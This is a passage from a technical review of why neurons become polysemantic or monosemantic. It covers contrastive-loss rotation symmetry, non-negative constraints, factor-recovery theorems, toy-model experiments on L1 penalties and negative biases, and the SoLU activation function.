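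This expectation holds less well when features occur together. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) analyses autoencoders whose inputs are sums of concepts with directions at right angles to each other. If every latent stands for one concept, each active latent removes exactly one unit of squared error. A latent that stands for two concepts removes two units when both are present, so it is more efficient for an autoencoder that can use only a few latents at a time.

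Suppose an autoencoder has two latents to represent two concepts, A and B, but can activate only one latent at a time. If it has one latent for each concept, its error is 1 whenever A and B occur together. If it instead has one latent for A and one for the combination of A and B, its error is 1 whenever B occurs alone. The second arrangement has a lower average error if B occurs with A more often than without it.

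Mencattini and colleagues prove that, for a given data distribution and class of autoencoders, requiring less polysemanticity can never reduce the error or the number of active latents needed. How much either increases depends on how often concepts occur together, and there may be no increase. They estimate the increase under strong simplifying assumptions, including that each latent stands for an all-or-nothing combination of concepts. Even so, their analysis shows that squared error protects against the kind of sharing in the four-feature example only because those features never occur together.

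### Why contrastive losses ignore the neuron axes

Contrastive losses have a more basic limitation. In InfoNCE, the encoder's output $f(x)$ appears only in dot products with other outputs. Let $R$ be any rotation, and replace every output $f(x)$ with $Rf(x)$. A rotation satisfies $R^\top R = I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, so

$$(Rf(x))^\top (Rf(x')) = f(x)^\top R^\top R\, f(x') = f(x)^\top f(x')$$

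Rotating an encoder's outputs leaves every dot product between them unchanged, so the contrastive loss stays the same. Wang and colleagues state this as a theorem for any objective that depends only on pairwise similarities of this kind and doesn't constrain the outputs, which covers nearly all contrastive losses in common use. Therefore, if one encoder minimises the loss, every rotation of it does too.

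Suppose an encoder with two output neurons maps all cats to (1, 0) and all cars to (0, 1), so each neuron responds to only one category. Rotating the outputs by 45 degrees moves cats to (0.71, 0.71) and cars to (−0.71, 0.71). The second neuron now responds equally to cats and cars, but any contrastive loss of this kind has the same value before and after the rotation.

The theorem does not prove that neurons in a contrastively trained network will be polysemantic, because the architecture or the optimiser could still align features with the axes. If nothing does, such alignment is very unlikely, since nearly every rotation of a space with hundreds of dimensions mixes all the coordinates.

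### What non-negativity changes

Requiring the outputs to be non-negative removes most of this freedom. Wang and colleagues illustrate it with the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

whose rows could be the outputs for cats and cars. A rotation by a small angle $\theta$ turns the second row into $(-\sin\theta, \cos\theta)$, which has a negative entry, and a rotation the other way makes the first row negative. The only change that keeps every entry non-negative and every dot product the same is to swap the two neurons.

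This works because the two vectors lie on the edges of the non-negative region. If cats were at 20 degrees from the first axis and cars at 60 degrees, both could rotate by up to 20 degrees toward that axis or 30 degrees away from it and stay non-negative. So non-negativity fixes the representation to the axes only if some inputs already lie on them.

Wang and colleagues prove what the best non-negative representation looks like, using a relative of InfoNCE called the spectral contrastive loss:

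$$L = -2\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\left(f(x)^\top f(x^-)\right)^2\right]$$

They assume that images come from $m$ latent classes, which are categories that nobody needs to have labelled, such as particular breeds of dog. The two images in a match are independent draws from the same latent class. An image may be ambiguous, so $P(c \mid x)$ is the probability that image $x$ belongs to class $c$, and $P(c)$ is the overall frequency of the class. If the encoder has $m$ output neurons, one for each class, the loss is lowest when

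$$\phi_j(x) = \frac{P(c_j \mid x)}{\sqrt{P(c_j)}}$$

Each neuron then shows how likely the image is to belong to one class. If every image belongs to exactly one class, only one neuron is active on each image. That neuron's activation is 2 if its class makes up a quarter of the images and 10 if its class makes up 1%.

The proof uses the link to matrix factorisation. Minimising this loss is equivalent to approximating a table whose entry for images $x$ and $x'$ is $P(x,x')/\sqrt{P(x)P(x')}$, where $P(x,x')$ is the probability of drawing the two as a match. Multiplying $\phi(x)^\top\phi(x')$ by $\sqrt{P(x)P(x')}$, as the factorisation requires, gives

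$$\frac{\sum_j P(c_j)\,P(x \mid c_j)\,P(x' \mid c_j)}{\sqrt{P(x)\,P(x')}}$$

The assumption about matches makes the numerator exactly $P(x,x')$. The approximation is therefore perfect, and no other encoder can do better.

Ordinary contrastive training could also reach this solution, since $\phi$ has no error with or without the constraint. But every rotation of $\phi$ would do equally well. Wang and colleagues therefore need a second theorem to show that non-negativity makes the solution unique. The theorem assumes that each latent class has at least one image that belongs to it with certainty.

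Such an image activates a single neuron, so its vector lies on that neuron's axis. Any other perfect solution must equal $\phi$ multiplied by some orthogonal matrix $T$ (a rotation or reflection). For each neuron $j$, multiplying a vector on its axis by $T$ gives a positive multiple of the $j$-th row of $T$, so no row can contain negative numbers. The rows are also at right angles to one another, which for non-negative vectors means that no two are positive in the same position. Each row therefore has a single nonzero entry, so $T$ can only reorder the neurons.

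### How realistic the assumptions are

Wang and colleagues checked whether any images belong to a single latent class, using networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. About 70% of images activated fewer than 20 output neurons. The most selective were 16 images that activated two, so no image strictly satisfied the condition. Wang and colleagues attribute this to noise in training and consider the assumption approximately true. The outputs were much sparser than those of ordinary contrastive training, but the theorem relies on images with a single active neuron to rule out rotations.

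The theorems also require enough neurons for each latent class to have its own. In a space with two non-negative coordinates, at most two nonzero vectors can be at right angles, so a third class would have to share a neuron with another. Because some outputs never activate, Wang and colleagues believe that real networks have more output neurons than latent classes. This is not strong evidence, since ReLU neurons can also stop activating permanently during training, a problem the paper mentions.

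The number of latent classes depends on how a class is defined. Two crops of the same photograph have far more in common than two photographs of the same breed of dog, so the crops are not independent draws from a breed. Wang and colleagues note that the independence assumption can always be satisfied by treating each original photograph as its own latent class. But the theorem would then require one neuron per photograph, which would be useless for interpretation and is impossible with a few hundred outputs.

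Photographs also contain more than one thing. Cui, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *Bayesian Gated Non-Negative Contrastive Learning*, give the example of a bird and a plane, each photographed against a blue sky. The loss rewards a neuron that responds to sky when two crops of the bird photograph form a match, but penalises the same neuron when the bird and plane photographs form a non-match. Cui and colleagues argue that these opposing effects roughly cancel on average but vary widely from batch to batch, which prevents the network from learning a clean representation.

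In their experiments on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, neurons that fired more often did have more variable gradients, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.82 over the course of training. The images that activated these neurons were also less consistent in class, but that is almost unavoidable, because a neuron that fires on 10% of images cannot fire only on a class that makes up 1% of them.

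A neuron that responds only to blue sky is monosemantic, but Cui and colleagues treat the sky neuron as a failure and propose a gate that switches such neurons off. The neuron violates the assumption that each neuron stands for one of several competing classes, which cannot describe a photograph showing both a bird and a sky.

### Recovering the factors behind the data

Another group of theorems replaces classes with continuous factors, such as an object's position, its colour and the direction of the light. These theorems concern whether an encoder trained only on matched and unmatched pairs of images can recover the factor values that produced each image.

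Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, prove that contrastive learning can recover the factors that generated the images, up to a rotation, under certain conditions. They assume that the factors form a vector $z$ distributed evenly over a sphere, and that an unknown process turns each $z$ into a different image. They also assume that the factors $\tilde z$ of a matching image are most likely to be close to $z$, with a probability density proportional to $e^{\kappa z^\top \tilde z}$, where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The encoder must be flexible enough, and the number of non-matching images must approach infinity.

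Under these conditions, InfoNCE measures how well the encoder's dot products predict which images are matches. The best possible encoder predicts this perfectly, which requires its dot products to be proportional to those between the true factors. A map between spheres that keeps dot products proportional must be a rotation or reflection, apart from a change of scale. The encoder therefore recovers all the factors, but because of the same rotation symmetry, each output neuron may respond to a mixture of them.

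Recovering each factor separately requires a different definition of similarity. Suppose the factors lie in a box instead of on a sphere, and the probability of a match falls off exponentially with an $L^p$ distance, where $p$ is at least 1 but not 2. For $p = 1$, this distance is the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates. Zimmermann and colleagues prove that if the contrastive loss uses the same distance, each output neuron follows exactly one factor, although the order, signs and scales of the factors may change. The result excludes $p = 2$ because that is ordinary straight-line distance, which rotations leave unchanged. With $L^1$ distance, the point (1, 0) is 1 from the origin, but turning it by 45 degrees increases the distance to 1.41. An L1 penalty favors the axes for the same reason.

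They tested the theory with ten artificial factors, which they scrambled with a random neural network. To see whether the encoder had recovered the factors one by one, they paired each output with a factor and averaged the correlations:

| Space of the factors and outputs | True distribution of matches | Distribution that the loss assumes | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Laplace ($p=1$) | Laplace | 98.6% |
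| Box | Normal ($p=2$) | Normal | 99.8% |
| Factors in a box, outputs unbounded | Laplace | Laplace | 98.6% |
| Factors in a box, outputs unbounded | Normal | Normal | 58.3% |

The scrambled data scored 46.6% without any encoder, so the last result is not much of an improvement. In that setting neither the loss nor the space of outputs favours the axes. The second row is more surprising, since the loss there is rotation-symmetric and the theorem does not apply. Zimmermann and colleagues think the box produced this result, because its sides are parallel to the axes. If so, it acted much like a non-negativity constraint, which also confines the outputs to a region with flat sides.

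Recovering the factors up to a linear transformation was much easier. In the main comparison of twelve settings, most of which violated the theorem's conditions, a linear regression from the outputs to the true factors always explained at least 98% of the variance. The figure dropped sharply only in a separate test, when the factors of all images were clustered more tightly than those of matching images, which made matches indistinguishable from non-matches. Linear recovery is usually enough for building a classifier on top of the encoder, but not for interpreting single neurons.

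Even recovery up to a rotation depends on how the matching images are made. Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024), in *InfoNCE*, argue that earlier theories assume either that all factors vary equally between matching images or that some do not vary at all, but that cropping and recolouring in practice change factors by different amounts. They proved that a generalised version of the loss can recover the factors in this case. On real images, it preserved information that ordinary training had lost, but classification accuracy fell.

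Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026), in *The Loss Is Not Enough*, identify a necessary condition for recovering the factors. Starting from any image, the procedure for making matches must have some chance of producing every combination of factors that occurs in the data. Common procedures may well violate this condition, since cropping a photograph of a dog never produces a cat. The paper proves that when the condition is violated, a distorted encoder can have a lower loss than any encoder that recovers the factors up to a rotation. A corrected version of the loss makes faithful encoders optimal again, but some distorted encoders are also optimal under it.

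None of these theorems deals with superposition, because they all give the encoder at least as many outputs as there are factors.

### Class means under supervised contrastive training

In *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Graf, Hofer and colleagues (2021) study the loss when labels define the matches. They assume $K$ equally large classes and an encoder that can place each image anywhere on a sphere, and prove that the loss is lowest when all images of a class share a single point and the $K$ points form a regular simplex. These points are all equally far apart and sum to zero, and the dot product of any two is $-1/(K-1)$ if each has length 1. The simplex needs at least $K-1$ dimensions. For three classes in two dimensions, it is the triangle of arrows 120 degrees apart that also served as an example of superposition.

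Because the points sum to zero, each neuron's values for the different classes also sum to zero. A neuron that is positive for one class must be negative for at least one other, so no neuron can respond to one class and stay at zero for the rest. If there are as many neurons as classes, the closest possible arrangement makes each neuron strongly positive for one class and slightly negative for all others. Rotating that simplex gives neurons that mix the classes in any proportion, without changing the loss. *Rethinking Representation Geometry in Supervised Contrastive Learning under Long-Tailed Data* (2026) still uses the simplex as the target, even for classes of very different sizes.

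Many image networks cannot reach a simplex because their encoder ends in a ReLU. A simplex requires negative dot products, and two vectors without negative entries cannot have one. Graf and colleagues saw this effect in ResNet-18, a standard network. With ten classes, its class means were visibly less separated than the theory predicted. With 100 classes, the required dot product is only about −0.01, and the discrepancy was too small to see.

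The best solution for non-negative outputs is much easier to interpret. Kini, Vakilian and colleagues (2023), in *Symmetric Neural-Collapse Representations with Supervised Contrastive Loss*, prove that all images of a class again share a single point, but the points for different classes are at right angles. This holds however unequal the class sizes are, as long as there are at least as many outputs as classes. Dot products between non-negative vectors of length 1 lie between 0 and 1, and the loss is lowest when the dot product is 1 for images of the same class and 0 for images of different classes.

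Non-negative vectors at right angles have no active neurons in common, so each neuron responds to at most one class. The theorem does not determine how many neurons a class gets or how its activity is divided among them. In experiments on four image datasets, Kini and colleagues found that networks approached this arrangement during training, and that adding the ReLU did not reduce accuracy.

The ReLU may matter more here than the contrastive loss. Graf and colleagues proved that ordinary classification training also has a simplex as its optimum when outputs can be negative. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) likewise attributes the right angles between class representations in two-layer networks to the ReLU. It notes that subtracting the average of all the class means turns this arrangement into a simplex. The two solutions have the same shape after that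 subtraction, but only the non-negative one has to line up with the neurons.

In this theorem, neurons become perfectly class-selective because the layer discards everything except the label. If every training image of a cat produces the same output, the neurons that respond to cats cannot distinguish a cat's face from its legs. The proof also treats the layer's outputs as free variables and leaves out the network that produces them. Earlier layers still have to detect faces and legs to recognise the cat, and the theorem allows a single neuron there to respond to both, or to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

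## Experiments on small networks with known features

Researchers train small networks on artificial data to see what arrangement of neurons results. Because they defined the features themselves, they can count the neurons that respond to more than one. They can also change a single condition, such as the number of neurons, and retrain the network.

Two sets of experiments used an L1 penalty on activations, with apparently opposite results. In one, the penalty left pairs of unrelated features on the same neuron. In the other, it helped give features their own neurons.

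### How two features end up on one neuron

In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) show that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough of them for every feature to have its own. They call this incidental polysemanticity because it comes from the random weights a network starts with. An earlier write-up, *Incidental polysemanticity*, gives the details.

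The network is an autoencoder, which means that it learns to reproduce its input. It has $n$ features and $m$ hidden neurons, with $m$ at least as large as $n$. Every input contains exactly one feature, at strength 1. Feature $i$ has a list of weights $W_i$, one for each hidden neuron, and these are the neurons' activations when the feature is present. The network uses the same weights to read features back out, so when feature $i$ is present, the output for feature $j$ is $\text{ReLU}(W_i \cdot W_j)$. The loss is

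$$L = \sum_i \Big[ \left(1-\|W_i\|^2\right)^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} \text{ReLU}(W_i \cdot W_j)^2 + \lambda \|W_i\|_1 \Big]$$

The first term is zero when the network reproduces feature $i$ at full strength. The second penalises any output for features that are absent. The third is the L1 penalty, where $\|W_i\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute activations.

The penalty makes neurons compete for each feature. Leaving out a constant factor, the first term pushes each weight up at a rate of $(1-\|W_i\|^2)\,|W_{ik}|$, which is larger for larger weights. The penalty pushes every nonzero weight down at the same rate, $\lambda$. A weight therefore grows only if its size is above

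$$\theta = \frac{\lambda}{1-\|W_i\|^2}$$

Suppose that $\lambda$ is 0.1 and that a feature has weights of 0.7 and 0.6 on two neurons and zero on the rest. Then $\|W_i\|^2$ is 0.85 and the threshold is about 0.67, so the larger weight grows while the smaller one shrinks to zero. The remaining weight settles at about 0.95. A real run starts with small random weights on all $m$ neurons. The threshold rises as the network represents the feature better, which eliminates larger and larger weights until only one is left. That weight is usually on the neuron that had the largest weight at the start.

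One neuron can end up representing two features. Suppose the same neuron starts with the largest weight for both dogs and aeroplanes. If the two weights have the same sign, a picture of a dog produces some output for aeroplanes, and the second term of the loss pushes both weights down until at least one reaches zero. If the weights have opposite signs, $W_i \cdot W_j$ is negative, and the ReLU turns it into the correct output of zero. Nothing then pushes the two features onto different neurons, and the neuron ends up with weights near +1 for dogs and −1 for aeroplanes. This solution has exactly the same loss as one with a separate neuron for each feature, including the L1 penalty, which does not depend on which axis a feature lies on.

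The number of such neurons follows from a short calculation. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of features. Any given pair has the same strongest neuron with probability $1/m$, and the signs are opposite half the time. The expected number of polysemantic neurons is therefore

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{m} \cdot \frac{1}{2} \approx \frac{n^2}{4m}$$

Lecomte and colleagues trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The number of polysemantic neurons fell with width as the formula predicted, with a constant close to ¼. For 256 neurons, the formula gives 64 polysemantic neurons, a quarter of the layer. For 4,096 neurons, or 16 for every feature, it still gives four.

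Widening the layer is therefore an inefficient remedy. Reducing the expected number of polysemantic neurons to one takes about 16,000 neurons for 256 features and 25 million for 10,000 features. *Incidental polysemanticity* proposes, but does not test, a remedy that needs fewer neurons. The method is to copy a polysemantic neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies so that the output stays the same, add a little noise to the incoming weights and continue training. Each copy might then keep one of the two features.

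The hidden neurons in this network have no ReLU. A ReLU neuron in an MLP layer cannot have an activation of −1, so it could not store dogs and aeroplanes in this way. The ratio $r$ that Jermyn and colleagues use would rate the shared neuron as perfectly monosemantic, because it counts negative activations as zero. *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests that ReLU neurons might share features in a different way, if other parts of the input make clear which feature is meant. Lecomte and colleagues also found that noise in the neurons' activity can have the same effect as the penalty. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* accepts the mechanism as established in simplified settings, but points out that a neuron's mixed responses do not show whether this mechanism or superposition produced them.

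### If features occur together

A commenter on *Incidental polysemanticity* objected that the result probably depends on the assumption that no two features occur together. If a dog and an aeroplane appear in the same input, the shared neuron receives +1 and −1, so its activation is zero and neither feature appears in the output. The commenter predicted that polysemanticity would fall greatly if features occurred independently, and would probably vanish if they were common enough and training lasted long enough.

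The authors agreed that the assumption matters but thought it fairly realistic, because most pairs of unrelated features seldom occur together, and they expected the competition between neurons to dominate. Neither side had run the experiment. Longer training might not help, because by the time two features settle on one neuron, the penalty has set their other weights to zero, and the post argues that interference is probably too weak to make those weights nonzero again.

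More co-occurrence does not always favour separate neurons. In the sparse autoencoders that Mencattini and colleagues analysed, merging features is advantageous when they often occur together, and even two independent features occur together on 81% of inputs if each is present on 90%. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025), an autoencoder trained on 256 artificial features clearly recovered them only while a measure of co-occurrence stayed below $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 1/16 for $n = 256$. Both papers concern a different kind of sharing from that in Lecomte and colleagues' network, where a shared neuron means "dog or aeroplane" and works only if the two do not occur together.

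The commenter also asked why the experiment needed an L1 penalty at all. Without it, sharing neurons would still not increase the loss, so one might expect even more polysemantic neurons. The authors agreed that every neuron would then respond to every feature, but considered this uninformative. With neither a penalty nor a nonlinearity in the hidden layer, the loss is rotation-symmetric, so individual neurons would have no special status. They added the penalty to give individual neurons that status. In the trained networks, every weight was either zero or close to 1 or −1.

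The L1 penalty aligned each feature with a neuron but did nothing to prevent two features from aligning with the same one. These experiments therefore don't show that the penalty makes neurons more polysemantic than they would be without it.

### Equal loss with very different neurons

Jermyn and colleagues used a task in which features do occur together. Each of 512 features is present independently on one input in 64, at a random strength between 0 and 1, so a typical input contains about eight. A fixed random matrix $P$ compresses the list of strengths $f$ into 64 numbers, $x = Pf$. The network then has to recover all 512 strengths:

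$$y = V_{\text{out}}\, \text{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\, x + b), \qquad L = \|f - y\|^2$$

The vector $b$ holds the biases, constants added to the neurons' inputs before the ReLU. Because 512 directions cannot all be at right angles in 64 dimensions, each feature's direction overlaps slightly with many others, and the network has to detect which features are present despite this overlap. The standard network has 1,024 neurons, two per feature.

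Jermyn and colleagues trained this network at several learning rates, which set how far the weights move at each step. The final losses were practically identical, but the neurons differed. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron and five had two. The remaining four had neurons with $r$ between 0.9 and 0.999, just below the threshold. At low learning rates, many neurons were polysemantic, and most of these fired for the majority of the 512 features. Jermyn and colleagues tried several ways to work out what these networks were computing, without success.

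The loss therefore does not favor one kind of network over the other, and in this task a network can have monosemantic neurons without performing worse. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively think that the two kinds sit at separate minima of the loss, because the networks did not change from one kind to the other after the loss had levelled off.

On a harder task, however, the more monosemantic networks had lower losses. Each network received the compressed difference between two lists of features and had to output the absolute difference for each feature.

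### Starting from negative biases

The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, and the polysemantic ones had slightly positive biases. A negative bias helps by removing interference from other features, as a rough calculation shows. If every feature's direction has length 1, two random directions in 64 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/8 in size. A neuron aligned with one feature's direction therefore picks up interference of around 0.2 from eight other features. A bias of −0.4 would remove nearly all of it, but the neuron would also fail to respond to its own feature when that feature is weak. In one trained network, a feature with a single neuron did produce almost no output until its strength reached about 0.4. When features were a quarter as common, which reduced interference, the cutoff fell to about 0.3.

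Jermyn and colleagues suggested a way to make networks monosemantic without changing the loss they end up minimising. They start the biases at small random values and subtract 1 from each. A neuron's input is typically much smaller than 1 at the start, so no neuron fires, and training cannot begin because the gradient through an inactive ReLU neuron is zero. They therefore apply weight decay to the biases alone, which steadily shrinks them towards zero. Eventually some neurons begin to fire on the inputs that activate them most strongly, and ordinary training takes over while the biases are still well below zero. They switch the decay off for the second half of training, so the final network is a minimum of the original loss.

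When their biases started out negative, networks trained at very low learning rates also became highly monosemantic, with losses comparable to those of networks that started with ordinary biases. The exact starting bias made little difference as long as it was below about $-\sqrt{\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is the frequency of each feature. In that range, 30% to 50% of neurons were monosemantic, or 0.6 to 1 monosemantic neurons per feature. The number dropped quickly when the starting bias was above that threshold.

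The speed of the decay is harder to get right. If it is too fast, the biases get close to zero before the network has learned most features, and more neurons end up polysemantic. If it is too slow, training takes much longer. Rare features need slower decay because the network has fewer examples to learn them from. The task with absolute differences also needs slower decay, and a negative starting bias was not enough on its own there. Jermyn and colleagues call the method "somewhat fragile" for this reason.

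They also compared negative starting biases with an L1 penalty on the activations of networks whose biases started around zero. The best of these networks was about as monosemantic as the one with negative biases, though its loss was slightly higher. A weak penalty left more neurons polysemantic, and a strong one damaged performance. The penalty changes which solutions have a low loss, while the starting biases only affect which solution training reaches. The two methods could be combined.

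An L1 penalty therefore did help in this network, probably because the network differs from Lecomte and colleagues' in two ways. Its neurons have a ReLU, so they cannot hold a second feature as a negative activation. Several features are also present at once, so features that share a neuron cause errors that the task loss can correct.

### Width and crowding

The loss fell as the layer grew to about 512 neurons, one for each feature, but barely changed after that. Adding more neurons mostly increased the number of monosemantic ones. Starting from negative biases made the loss slightly worse in networks with 256 to 512 neurons and slightly better in wider ones. Jermyn and colleagues take this as weak evidence that polysemanticity compensates for having too few neurons. Even so, many neurons became monosemantic in networks with fewer neurons than features when the biases started out negative.

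Wide layers take a lot of computation to run, so Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce it by leaving out connections. Before training, they chose at random which connections to keep, which is a crude form of weight sparsity because training doesn't affect the choice. Even moderate sparsity raised the loss so much that a smaller dense network did better for the same amount of computation.

Monosemantic neurons were most common when each input contained about 16 features, and had almost disappeared at 128. The commenter predicted the reverse for Lecomte and colleagues' autoencoder, but the tasks aren't comparable. With 128 features in 64 dimensions, no network can recover the features exactly, and even the best estimates have to depend on the whole input.

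### What the remaining polysemantic neurons compute

Even the most monosemantic networks kept a group of highly polysemantic neurons. With negative starting biases, this group had exactly 65 neurons at every learning rate. Its size varies with the number of input dimensions, with 33 neurons for 32 dimensions and 130 for 128. Its closeness to 64, the value of $n^2/4m$ for 512 features and 1,024 neurons, is a coincidence. Each neuron in the group also responds to a large share of the features instead of two.

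Jermyn and colleagues worked out what the group does by treating it as a linear function. They multiplied $P$ by the weights into these neurons and then by the weights out of them, which gives a 512 × 512 matrix from true feature strengths to outputs. It turned out to be close to the identity matrix, the one that returns its input unchanged, or at least as close as a matrix can get when everything has to pass through 64 numbers. This explains the size of the group, since about 64 neurons are enough for the best such matrix and more would add nothing. (Jermyn and colleagues do not know why there is usually one extra.)

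The group therefore adds a small amount to each feature's output, in proportion to the feature's apparent strength. The diagonal entries of such a matrix add up to about 64, so they average 64/512, or 0.125, which fits the measured additions of 0.09 to 0.16 of the feature's strength. The monosemantic neurons output nothing for a feature that appears weak, because it is probably interference. But it might be real, so the best estimate is slightly above zero, and the polysemantic neurons supply that small amount. Their positive biases keep them out of the ReLU's flat region, so they behave almost linearly.

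The features that activate any one of these neurons would seem unrelated, and describing a single neuron would not help much, but as a group the neurons have a simple function. A sparsity penalty strong enough to silence them would raise the share of monosemantic neurons but make the network's estimates worse.

Giving a feature a second monosemantic neuron was also useful. With one ReLU neuron, the output for a feature can only stay at zero up to some point and then rise in a straight line. A second neuron adds another bend, so the output can stay at zero for weak signals, rise steeply for ambiguous ones and then follow the feature's true strength closely.

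### Specialised neurons without a penalty

A penalty or a special starting point is not always necessary. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons on clustered data. The simplest version has 25 clusters and 60 input coordinates. Each cluster has a different raised coordinate, which identifies the cluster. The number to predict depends on another coordinate, also different for each cluster. The network receives no cluster labels and trains on squared error with no sparsity term.

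Abedsoltan and colleagues call a neuron specialised if its weights point almost entirely towards the coordinates that matter for one cluster. Such a neuron can still fire for other clusters, because the predictive coordinate also takes large values in their inputs. They therefore also measure the share of a neuron's squared activation that comes from its own cluster, and count the neuron as predominantly active there if the share is above one half. They test four activation functions: ReLU; GELU, a smooth version of ReLU; and two gated versions, ReGLU and SwiGLU, in which each neuron multiplies two weighted sums after applying a nonlinearity to one of them. A harder version of the task has 50 clusters with overlapping directions.

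| Activation function | Specialised, 25 clusters | Of these, mostly active for own cluster | Specialised, 50 clusters | Of these, mostly active for own cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 15.7% | 65.7% | 22.2% | 99.5% |
| GELU | 77.7% | 45.7% | 74.6% | 65.4% |
| ReGLU | 44.3% | 95.6% | 75.3% | 99.2% |
| SwiGLU | 57.7% | 71.8% | 39.9% | 68.9% |

The percentages of specialised neurons are calculated out of the neurons that contribute noticeably to the output. These made up most of the layer in the ReLU networks and numbered between about 250 and 700 in the others. Multiplying the columns gives the share of contributing neurons that passed both tests. With 25 clusters, this was about 10% for ReLU and 42% for ReGLU, and with 50 clusters it was 22% and 75%. The choice of activation function therefore had a large effect on interpretability, although it is usually made for other reasons.

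The test is much more lenient than Jermyn and colleagues' threshold. A neuron that responds at 0.9 to one cluster and at 0.3 to each of ten others would have a share of 0.47 and narrowly fail. With nine others, it would be on the borderline.

Abedsoltan and colleagues also prove, for a simplified version of the task, that every neuron's weights align with a single cluster early in training if the starting weights are small enough. The neuron's random starting direction determines the cluster, and all clusters are equally likely. This randomness does less harm than in Lecomte and colleagues' autoencoder, where each feature ends up on a randomly chosen neuron. Two features can then land on the same neuron, and avoiding this takes a number of neurons that grows with the square of the number of features. When each neuron instead ends up with a randomly chosen cluster, the only risk is that some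 cluster gets no neuron. For 25 clusters, 196 neurons are enough to make this less than 1% likely. However, the theorem covers only the direction of the weights and does not show that the neurons stay inactive for other clusters.

### How artificial the features are

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the features. That makes counting possible, but it also means that the data contain no other features. A neuron in a language model may respond to something that is half one feature and half another, or to something that no researcher would think to list.

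Most of the tasks also require the network to output the features themselves. Jermyn and colleagues' main network has a separate output for each feature, which could be why its neurons separate them. They partly ruled this out with a task where the network had to output 64 random mixtures of the 512 features instead. With negative starting biases, the network still developed roughly one monosemantic neuron per feature.

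The assumption that features are unrelated is harder to avoid. Features never occur together in Lecomte and colleagues' experiments and occur independently in Jermyn and colleagues', whereas words such as "December" and "Christmas" tend to appear in the same passages. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) used known features with realistic correlations. They recorded which of 10,000 common words occur in each chunk of Wikipedia text and trained an autoencoder to compress and reconstruct these lists. When the compression was severe, or when weight decay kept the weights small, the autoencoder represented related words with similar directions. The presence of "December" then raised the output for "Christmas", which usually improved the reconstruction.

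Interference between related features is useful evidence in this autoencoder, whereas in Jermyn and colleagues' task it is only noise, and the negative biases work by removing it. When features are correlated, a network that ignores such weak signals might lose useful information, and the most monosemantic solution might no longer be among the best. Prieto and colleagues' experiment cannot settle whether this happens, because their hidden layer has no nonlinearity and so nothing pushes features to align with neurons. They also studied the directions of features and did not count polysemantic neurons.

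None of these networks was trained with a contrastive objective. *Toward Understanding the Feature Learning Process of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning* (2021) offers a theory of how contrastive training picks out sparse signals in data, in which the alterations used to make matching images are important. In one supporting experiment, neurons in four layers of AlexNet, an older image network, fired more sparsely on CIFAR-10 photographs when the alterations included colour distortion. This result is about how often the neurons fire, and the photographs have no list of known features that could be used to check what the neurons respond to.

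Lecomte et al., Jermyn et al., Abedsoltan et al. and Prieto et al. all train their networks on squared error. Language models usually train on cross-entropy, which can favour shared neurons, so Jermyn et al.'s finding that monosemantic networks can match polysemantic ones may not carry over to them.

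## A language model activation function that makes neurons compete

The networks in the previous section were small, and most of their data was artificial. In *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic tested a form of activation sparsity in language models trained on ordinary text, the largest of which had about 50 billion parameters. They replaced the activation function in the MLP layers with the softmax linear unit (SoLU), which shrinks a neuron's output when other neurons in the layer are more active. SoLU adds no penalty to the loss and, unlike TopK, does not force any neuron to exactly zero, so the sparsity is only approximate.

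### How the competition works

Elhage and colleagues' ordinary models use GELU, which multiplies each neuron's input $x_i$ by a number between 0 and 1, roughly $\text{sigmoid}(1.7x_i)$. That number depends only on the neuron's own input. SoLU uses a softmax instead, which depends on the whole layer:

$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

The fractions add up to 1 across the layer, so one neuron can have a large fraction only if the others have small ones.

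Suppose a layer has four neurons with inputs (4, 1, 4, 1). The exponentials are 54.6 for the strong neurons and 2.7 for the weak ones, and they sum to 114.6. Each strong neuron gets a fraction of 0.48 and each weak one a fraction of 0.024. Multiplying each input by its fraction gives outputs of about (1.9, 0.024, 1.9, 0.024), which raises the ratio of strong to weak from 4 to about 80.

If the inputs are (1, 1, 1, 1), every neuron gets a fraction of ¼ and the output is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). Activity spread over many neurons shrinks even when it starts out stronger. For example, a feature on a single neuron, (4, 0, 0, 0), and a feature spread over four, (2, 2, 2, 2), are vectors of the same length. SoLU turns the first into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), which keeps 95% of its length, and the second into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which keeps 25%.

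Like an L1 penalty, SoLU therefore favours features that lie on the neuron axes. But neurons compete only within a single token, so two features that never occur together can still share a neuron.

### What LayerNorm restored

Elhage and colleagues found that models with SoLU alone generally performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and the loss in performance was greater for larger models. They removed this loss by adding a LayerNorm after the SoLU. LayerNorm is a standard operation that subtracts the average of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset to each entry.

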